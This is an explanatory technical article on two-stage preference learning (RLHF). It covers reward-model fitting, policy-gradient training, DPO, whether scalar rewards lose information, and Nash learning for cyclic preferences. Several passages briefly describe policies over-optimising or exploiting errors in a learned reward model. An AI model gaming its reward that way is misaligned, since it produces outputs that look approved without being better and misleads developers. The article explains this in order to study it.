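# Scalar rewards as an information bottleneck in two-stage preference learning

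## How human judgements become one score and then a policy

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a usable measure of success, such as how helpful an answer is or how closely a robot's tumble resembles a backflip. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to these judgements. The model takes in an output and returns a single number meant to track human approval. They then train the system to produce outputs that raise that number.

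*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with slight changes in data collection. RLHF is now one of several steps in training a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it after a stage where the model learns to imitate good answers and alongside newer training on problems whose answers a program can check.

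In the two-stage pipeline, the annotators' judgements reach the trained system only through the reward model's score. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes this score as an information bottleneck. Assessing that claim requires knowing what goes into the score and how training uses it.

### Policies and trajectories

A policy is the trained system seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or responses. A trajectory is a complete sequence of behaviour that someone could judge.

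For a language model, the trajectory is the full response to a prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the example of a prompt requesting a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Another mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics. The policy gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

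For a robot, the trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. Their annotators compared pairs of segments, clips of one to two seconds, rather than whole runs, and said which they preferred. After 900 of these queries, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again.

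Hopper's policy began with random parameters, whereas a language model can already write when preference training begins. The model at that point is the reference policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard choice as a model that developers have already fine-tuned on pairs of prompts and desirable outputs.

### The first stage: fitting the reward model

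Most pipelines ask annotators to compare trajectories rather than score each one. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On their robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, neither target was consistently better.

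Human judgements are collected in different formats. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* picked the best of four continuations. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Whatever the format, the usual training example is a pair with a winner and a loser.

To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

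$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points determining the predicted odds of a win. Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer (A) a score of 2, the vague answer (B) a score of 1, and a third answer (C), which claims that the sky reflects the sea, a score of 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 0.73. The gap between B and C is also 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator will prefer B to C is also 0.73. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, 2, which raises the predicted probability of preferring A to 0.88.

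Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions agree with the labels as well as they can. For each pair the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the annotator chose A over C, as predicted, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose C, the loss is 2.13, and the next update raises C's score and lowers A's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't occur, so here an unexpected label moves the scores about seven times as far as an expected one.

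The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is a convention. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would fit the same labels equally well. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Lambert stresses that the Bradley–Terry form is only a useful approximation. Annotators also make mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten was random, however large the difference in scores.

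The reward model for text is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Some developers now use generative reward models, which produce their assessment as text, but scalar reward models are still in ordinary use. *RLBFF* (2025) reports training both kinds, and limiting the scalar Bradley–Terry model to one pass over its human preference data because such models overfit after that.

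### The second stage: raising the score

Developers now hold the reward model fixed, at least for a while, and train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x, y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts $x$. The first term is the expected score of the policy's own responses $y$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over those responses, and $\beta$ sets its price. The penalty protects what the model learned earlier. It also restrains over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that please the reward model without being any better.

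For a fixed prompt this objective has an exact solution, which Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, state as

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the three answers about the sky, let the reference policy give each a probability of one third, and set $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives A 0.67, B 0.24 and C 0.09. It keeps producing the worse answers some of the time, because abandoning them would cost more in penalty than it gains in score. Halving $\beta$ raises A to 0.87. The starting point matters too. If the reference policy had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would still produce B slightly more often than A (0.38 against 0.34), despite A's higher score.

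A real language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z$, so developers approach the solution by small steps with a policy gradient. They sample trajectories from the current policy, score them, and change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected score. Leaving the penalty aside, Lambert derives that direction as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big(R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

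Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, and $a_t$ the action the policy took in state $s_t$. The derivation starts from the probability of a trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses to them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because $\theta$ does not affect them. For each action in the trajectory, the resulting formula takes the change to $\theta$ that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the score $R(\tau)$. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the formula includes no information about how the reward model arrived at it or what change to the response would have improved it.

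Raw scores make poor multipliers. If every response scores between 100 and 102, the update makes all of them more likely and the useful differences drown in sampling noise. Practitioners therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better a trajectory scored than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, computes it with a second learned model, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come at each point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

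$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.82. The advantages are therefore 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so training makes A more likely and C less likely, with equal weight, and leaves B alone. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. As Lambert discusses, this gives prompts whose responses barely differ in score as much weight as prompts whose responses differ a lot. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division for this reason. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

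*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Training with verifiable rewards now uses the same formula, but a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the workhorse of that field and notes that many implementations set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) still gives the advantage in its original form.

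### Where the number attaches

"One scalar per trajectory" is a fair description of both examples, but it means something different in each.

A language model's response usually gets a single score, which the reward model produces at the final token after processing the prompt and the complete response. Lambert compares this to a bandit problem, in which an agent takes one action and receives one reward, because the whole response counts as a single action. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage. PPO's advantages can differ from token to token, because of the value function and because implementations often apply the drift penalty to each token, but those differences do not come from any further human judgement. Exceptions include process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, and a version of GRPO tested in *DeepSeekMath*, in which a token's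 advantage is the sum of the standardised rewards for the steps that end at or after it.

In control tasks the reward model gives a number for every step, $r(s_t, a_t)$. People do not label steps, though. They label segments, and the loss compares sums:

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

Suppose a clip has three steps. A reward model that scores them 2, 0, 0 makes the same prediction about the clip as one that scores them 0, 0, 2, so no label on that clip can distinguish the two models. Labels on other clips may, because the same function has to score every step in the data, and a step's own value gradually becomes clearer as it appears alongside different steps. The step scores are therefore inferred from judgements about whole clips. Kang and colleagues use this formulation to describe earlier work, and *The Trajectory Alignment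 Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still calls it the standard framework.

### Offline and online training

Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training uses fresh samples from the current policy. Kang and colleagues study the strict offline case, in which the agent can neither act in the environment nor ask for more labels. It receives a set of recorded trajectories, some perhaps from bad or even random policies, and an annotator's preferences between some of the pairs. The usual two-stage solution is to fit a reward model to the preferences, use it to assign a reward to every recorded step, and run an existing offline algorithm on the result.

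Language-model pipelines tend to combine online and offline data. The policy trains on responses it has just generated, while the human comparisons used to fit the reward model may be weeks or months old. Teams can refresh these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes collecting new ones on the current best policy and fitting a new reward model, although most of its data came from the earlier supervised models. Direct methods, which train the policy on preferences without fitting a separate reward model, also have offline and online versions.

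Stale labels can hurt performance a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, their system did poorly. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model had captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

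### What annotators know and the score omits

An annotator who prefers one trajectory to another often knows which part of it led to that preference. For example, a Hopper clip may be fine until the landing. But the label applies only to the whole clip or, for text, the whole response.

Annotators also have reasons for their choices, and some interfaces collect them. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows an early Anthropic interface with room for notes on the conversation. The Bradley–Terry loss does not use these notes. Reasons can still affect the reward model through the annotators' choices. A model fitted to thousands of comparisons may learn to score factual errors low, but a low score by itself does not identify the error.

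Developers often record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, on scales that run from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other. Lambert describes scales of five and eight points, and notes that teams commonly reduce the answer to a binary label before fitting the reward model. Meta's Llama 2 was a partial exception. Its loss function included a term that required a wider gap between the two scores when the annotator's preference was strong. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns reflects how reliably people prefer A to B rather than how much they prefer it, so a slight improvement that everybody notices produces a large gap.

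Rankings also don't record the criteria behind them. InstructGPT's annotators rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or broke a constraint in the instruction, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. The meaning of those rankings depended on the annotators' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator could therefore have correctly ranked the same two responses in opposite orders for the two purposes.

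Annotators also disagree with each other. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If seven out of ten annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 0.85. The gap is the same if all ten are torn and each would choose A seven times out of ten. The fitted score therefore does not distinguish a divided group from a group of hesitant individuals, or record who preferred which option. Some judgements do not reach the reward model. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that two clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or that they could not compare them, but excluded the "cannot compare" answers from the data.

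## The bottleneck argument, and when a score loses nothing

Kang and colleagues claim in a single sentence that scalar rewards may create an information bottleneck in complex tasks, "such as non-Markovian tasks", and lead to suboptimal behaviour. A task is non-Markovian when the value of a step depends on what happened earlier. For instance, opening a door may be useful only if the robot has already picked up the parcel. The claim is hedged, and the abstract describes the learned reward as "assumed to be an information bottleneck of the learning process", so the bottleneck is a motive for their method rather than something they set out to measure. They give two further reasons for doing without a reward model. Maximising a learned reward is not the same goal as producing the trajectory annotators like most, and a policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Both reasons concern a score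 that is wrong, rather than one that carries too little information.

They cite Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), *Scalar reward is not enough*, for the bottleneck itself. That paper replies to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an agent with conflicting objectives needs a reward with several components. The paper discusses what kind of reward an agent should have, but it does not examine what happens when developers fit a reward model to human comparisons. It therefore supports the view that some goals do not reduce to one number, but does not establish whether a reward model lost anything useful from a given set of comparisons.

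### The argument in four premises

The argument needs four premises, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. The feedback holds more than the score. This is false if someone who knows the scores can predict the annotators' judgements as well as anyone could.
2. Fitting the reward model discards the extra information. This is false if the information survives in the reward model indirectly, for example in the way the score changes when someone edits the response.
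3. The discarded information would change the best policy. This is false if any two sets of feedback that lead to the same scores also call for the same policy.
4. Another method could use that information. This is false if the alternative discards it too, or needs more data to exploit it than anyone has.

If all four hold, the two-stage pipeline produces a worse policy than the feedback would allow. It is easy to accept that feedback contains more information than a score and that some of it is lost, since developers often discard annotators' notes and strength ratings before fitting any model. It is harder to establish whether the loss makes the policy worse and whether any other method avoids it.

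### The data-processing inequality

There is a theorem behind the intuition that a detour through a reward model can only lose information. Let $W$ stand for what the annotators want, $D$ for the feedback they give, $r$ for the reward model and $\pi$ for the trained policy. In the two-stage pipeline these form a chain. $W$ influences $D$, developers compute $r$ from $D$ and then $\pi$ from $r$, and nothing about $W$ reaches the policy by another path. The data-processing inequality for this chain is

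$$I(W;\pi) \le I(W;r) \le I(W;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. For someone who has $D$, the reward model adds nothing about $W$, so $I(W;D,r) = I(W;D)$. The same quantity also splits into $I(W;r) + I(W;D \mid r)$. Therefore

$$I(W;D) - I(W;r) = I(W;D \mid r) \ge 0$$

The loss is the information the feedback adds about $W$ once the reward model is known, and it is zero when the feedback adds none.

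Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply the inequality to language models. They add that sampling from the policy cannot recover the lost information. The reward model scores these fresh responses, so they add no new human judgements.

The reward model caps what the policy can learn from the feedback only if the feedback reaches the policy through the reward model alone. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made the reference policy for their dialogue experiments by fine-tuning a model on the responses annotators had preferred. If a two-stage pipeline started from such a model, feedback would also reach the policy through that fine-tuning, bypassing the reward model.

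Even when the chain holds, the inequality does not show that the two-stage pipeline is worse. A direct method also forms a chain, from $W$ to $D$ to $\pi$, so its policy is subject to the same upper limit, $I(W;D)$, and the inequality does not rank the two policies. It also weights every bit about $W$ equally, including bits about preferences between answers that no sensible policy would give.

Suppose annotators compare each pair of the three answers about the sky ten times. On Monday A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C nine times. On Tuesday A beats B nine times, B beats C nine times, and A beats C only seven times. If the reward model is free to give each answer any score, the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on how many comparisons each pair received and on each answer's total wins. Those totals are 16, 10 and 4 on both days. The fitted scores are therefore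 identical, with gaps of 0.97 between A and B and between B and C, so nobody could tell from the reward model which day's labels it was trained on.

Whether this matters depends on the annotators. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the two days differ only by chance, and a method that responded to the difference would be fitting noise. But under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B and B beats C nine times in ten, A should beat C almost 99 times in 100. If Tuesday's 70 per cent persisted over thousands of comparisons, it would be a real feature of people's preferences that the fitted scores had lost.

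### Sufficient scores

A score is sufficient if the best policy can be computed from it as well as from the original feedback. A sufficient score may still discard almost all the information in that feedback. Suppose an operator has 3,000 comparisons and must choose one of the three answers to show every user. The choice contains at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits, so nearly all the information in the comparisons is lost. If the chosen answer is the best one, the operator could not have chosen better with all the comparisons in hand.

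Whether a score is sufficient depends on the objective. This operator uses only which answer comes first, but the penalised objective used in RLHF also depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave B a probability of 0.24. Scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 put the answers in the same order, but B's probability falls to 0.16.

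Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formal test for whether feedback determines a reward well enough. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $f(R)$ the feedback that a reward $R$ would generate if labels were unlimited, and $g(R)$ the best policy under $R$. The feedback is sufficient for finding the policy if

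$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every candidate $R'$. Several rewards may fit the feedback equally well, and this does no harm as long as they all lead to the same policy.

Comparisons pass the test when annotators make mistakes of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete trajectories then determine the reward, except for changes that don't affect the best policy, such as changes to rewards for steps that can never occur. Perfectly reliable comparisons can fail. Suppose a robot must choose between a certain outcome B and a coin toss between A and C. If A, B and C score 2, 1.5 and 0, it should take B, because the toss is worth 1 on average. If they score 2, 0.5 and 0, it should toss the coin. An annotator who never errs gives the same labels in both cases. A Bradley–Terry annotator prefers B to C 82 per cent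 of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second, so the error rate distinguishes them.

These results assume unlimited data, annotators whose errors follow the model exactly, and a policy that will be used in the environment where the reward was learned. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward can be sufficient in one environment and almost unconstrained in another with different dynamics.

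Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) reach a similar conclusion with finite data in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. They start by noting that anyone who knows the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, so preferences arguably contain less information than rewards. This reverses the bottleneck argument but doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because they mean the true reward, whereas a pipeline has only an estimate of it made from the preferences.

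They then show how to solve a preference problem with an ordinary reward-based algorithm. Their interface keeps every reward function compatible with the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these candidates all give roughly the same value for the difference in reward between that trajectory and one fixed comparison trajectory. If so, it returns that value without collecting any human comparisons. Otherwise, it collects repeated human comparisons of the two trajectories, converts the win rate into a score difference, and removes the candidates that do not fit.

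The resulting policy is within a chosen tolerance of the best one, with high probability. The algorithm needs no more interaction with the environment than it would have needed with true rewards, and the number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the set of possible rewards is, rather than on how many trajectories the algorithm tries. The guarantee has conditions:

- The true reward belongs to a set of functions known in advance.
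- The curve that turns score differences into preference probabilities is also known.
- That curve has a slope of at least some $\alpha > 0$ everywhere in the relevant range.
- The algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards.

If the curve is unknown, or flat because annotators never err, the feedback may not determine the best policy. This agrees with the coin-toss example.

The number of human comparisons needed could still be enormous, since the bound on it grows with $1/\alpha^2$. For the logistic curve, this factor is about 90 if the largest possible gap between scores is 2, and nearly 500 million if it is 10, because annotators who almost always agree reveal little about the size of a gap. The interface also allows more comparisons to be collected during learning, which the strict offline setting of Kang and colleagues rules out. The result shows that passing through a scalar need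 not lose any information in principle, under a model of annotators that may not hold, but it gives no guarantee for a fixed dataset.

### One number and a whole function

"Scalar reward" can mean either the number that a reward model gives to a single trajectory or the reward function, which is the trained network that can give a number to any trajectory. A single number is a poor description of a backflip or an essay, but the function contains much more information.

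A scalar function can represent any ranking of a finite set of trajectories, as long as the ranking contains no cycles. Ten responses have more than three million possible strict orders, and each order has a set of scores that produces it. A function can also store details that no single score contains. If two responses are identical except that one contains a factual error, the difference between their scores shows how much the reward model penalises the error. A developer who scored thousands of such pairs could learn a great deal about what annotators disliked.

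The policy learns about the reward function roughly by trying many responses and receiving a number for each. Because each number carries little information, learning is slower, but with unlimited sampling this does not change which policy is best under the function. In practice sampling is limited, so a narrow signal can still hurt. It does so because the search takes many samples, not because the reward model is missing information.

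Kang and colleagues contrast the scalar reward with their own method, which represents each trajectory as a vector and makes the policy depend on that vector. They say the vector space captures more task-related information than a scalar reward. This is true when comparing a single trajectory's vector with its score, but it does not follow that the vector space holds more information about people's preferences than the whole reward function does.

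The difficulty in their example of non-Markovian tasks also comes from what the reward function receives as input, not from its scalar output. A reward of the form $r(s_t, a_t)$ cannot make the value of opening the door depend on whether the robot is carrying the parcel, unless the state records this. A reward model that processes the complete trajectory can, while still outputting one number. Reward models for text usually work this way. For control tasks, Kang and colleagues themselves describe an earlier two-stage method, Preference Transformer, whose rewards are non-Markovian.

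### The score inside Direct Preference Optimization

Direct methods might seem to be the obvious way to avoid the bottleneck, since they have no separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same objective that RLHF maximises. Written out as sums for one prompt, that objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

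Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives the solution stated earlier, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective shows why it is the solution:

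$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the sky answers' scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The step that makes DPO possible is to run this calculation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

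$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

In the example, the log-ratios for A, B and C are 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309. Each is lower than the original score by $\log Z = 1.309$, so the gaps between adjacent responses are still 1. $Z$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't need to be computed.

Rafailov and colleagues put the log-ratios into the usual Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's scores. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

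$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Training adjusts the policy itself to reduce this loss. As in fitting a reward model, each pair's weight is the probability that the current scores give to the wrong outcome. Training starts at the reference policy, where every log-ratio is zero, so each pair begins with a weight of one half. Once the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, the pair's weight falls to 0.27.

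DPO removes the separate reward network, but its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, is still a single number for each response, calculated from the trained policy and the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in this form, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. DPO can therefore represent exactly the sets of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

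A win for DPO over RLHF is therefore not, by itself, evidence that scalars are the bottleneck. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to continue film reviews positively, using preference labels generated from a sentiment classifier. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true score. In that comparison PPO had no fitted reward model, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation rather than from information lost in fitting one.

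### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the two-stage pipeline and the direct method produce the same policy. They treat a policy as a reward model by using the logarithm of the probability it gives to a complete response as that response's score. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies a network can represent, $R(\Pi)$ the set of scoring functions obtained from them this way, and $R$ the set of functions the separate reward model can represent.

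Theorem 2.2 covers training without a reference policy. In place of the KL penalty there is a bonus for entropy (the randomness of the policy), with a weight of one. Its assumptions are:

- $R = R(\Pi)$, so the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores.
- Both fit the same comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
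- Each optimum is unique. If there are several, the theorem holds for the sets of optima.
- The environment is deterministic and known, as in text generation, where each action adds a token.

The proof uses the fact that minimising the same loss over the same set of functions gives the same function. The best reward model is therefore identical to the log-probability of the best directly trained policy. Suppose that policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The reward model then scores them −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. In the second stage, with an entropy bonus of weight one, the best policy gives each answer a probability equal to the exponential of its score, which recovers 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

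Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of weight one. It keeps the other assumptions and also requires $\Pi$ to contain two policies, the one that minimises the DPO loss among all conceivable policies and the one that minimises the same loss without the reference policy. Under these conditions, the two-stage pipeline produces the DPO policy.

Neither theorem requires a large dataset, good coverage of possible responses, or annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the data is poor, both methods produce the same poor policy.

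The assumption that $R = R(\Pi)$ fails when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, or when it processes only the current step while the policy has access to the whole history. Shi and colleagues analyze what happens with unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy, both DPO and the two-stage pipeline find that policy. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO still finds it, while the two-stage pipeline never does better and sometimes does worse.

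The three answers can illustrate this proved case of a bottleneck. Let their true scores be 2, 1 and 0, but suppose the reward model can detect only whether an answer names Rayleigh scattering, so it must give B and C the same score. Fitted to unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, it scores A 1.42 above both. The resulting policy gives A a probability of 0.675 and B and C 0.16 each, so it produces C, the false answer about the sea, nearly twice as often as the best policy does. Its value under the true objective is 1.27, compared with 1.31 for the best policy. A reward model that could distinguish B from C would fix the problem while still outputting one number.

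Two-stage training has the advantage in the opposite case, where the reward model is strong enough but the policy network cannot represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage training then finds the best policy the network can represent, whereas DPO may not. In small experiments with GPT-2 Large, online DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers, and two-stage training did better when they gave it the true reward and restricted the policy.

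The assumption of exact optimisation can fail when scores are noisy or nearly equal. A policy gradient estimated from a limited number of responses may fail to separate two good answers, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Giving every token in a response the same advantage has a similar effect, because training then needs many more samples to identify which tokens mattered. A failed assumption is also needed to explain why two-stage training often succeeds in practice. Swamy and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple reward functions more readily than complicated policies, so training effectively searches a smaller set of rewards than $R = R(\Pi)$ implies.

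Two other kinds of loss violate none of the assumptions. If developers discard annotators' written reasons before training, the reward model and DPO receive the same bare pairs. If people's preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, both methods still fit a score to them and get the same wrong answer. Swamy and colleagues themselves call the Bradley–Terry assumption unreasonable when the data combine judgements from different annotators. A comparison of DPO with RLHF cannot detect these losses, because they affect both methods equally. Detecting them requires a method that uses the written reasons, or one that does not assume every trajectory has a score.

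## Preferences that no single score can represent

Suppose annotators compare three answers, A, B and C, with every pairing equally common. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. The second stage then can't increase the reward by favoring any answer, and the drift penalty makes training return the reference policy.

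Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If each pair is compared equally often, a reward model that fits one score per answer scores all three the same, so the scores give no reason to change the reference policy. But if that policy produces A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, a policy that always answers C beats it about 62 per cent of the time, counting identical answers as a draw. This improvement can be found from the labels but not from the scores. Always answering C still loses to B two times in three. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so nothing beats it.

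*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives the condition for comparisons to fit a single score. Let $\nu_{ij}$ measure how strongly $i$ beats $j$, which for Bradley–Terry is the logarithm of the odds. A score exists only if, for every three items,

$$\nu_{ij} + \nu_{jk} + \nu_{ki} = 0$$

In the cycle, each term is $\log 2$, so the sum is 2.08. The condition can also fail without a cycle. In the earlier case, A beats B and B beats C nine times in ten, but A beats C only seven times in ten. The sum is 3.55, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. A fitted score recovers that order, and its only error is in how reliably people prefer one answer to another.

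*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that when preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores depend heavily on which pairs the developers collected. If the data include A against B and B against C but never A against C, A's fitted score is 0.69 higher than B's, and B's is 0.69 higher than C's. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then produces A 57 per cent of the time and C 14 per cent, even though people prefer C to A. Leaving out a different pair would give a different answer the highest score.

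### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses to a prompt and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. For the cycle, both players use the uniform mix.

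The practical version charges both players for drifting from the reference policy, at a price $\tau$. For one prompt, the equilibrium then satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

With the 80/10/10 reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, this gives A 63 per cent, B 7 per cent and C 30 per cent. The two-stage pipeline would return 80/10/10 for any value of $\tau$.

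The formula matches the solution to the ordinary RLHF objective, with $P(y \succ \pi^*)$ in place of the reward. The equilibrium policy is therefore the best policy for a particular scalar reward, the chance that a response beats one from the equilibrium policy itself. A single number per response is enough to train it. But when preferences form a cycle, developers cannot fix the score before training, because the right score depends on what the policy ends up producing.

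Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by repeatedly mixing the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent, then raising the probability of responses that tend to beat that opponent. For policies small enough to store as a table, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium after $T$ steps is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For language models, they sample one response from the current policy and one from the opponent. The multiplier in the policy gradient is then the preference probability minus one half, minus the drift penalty.

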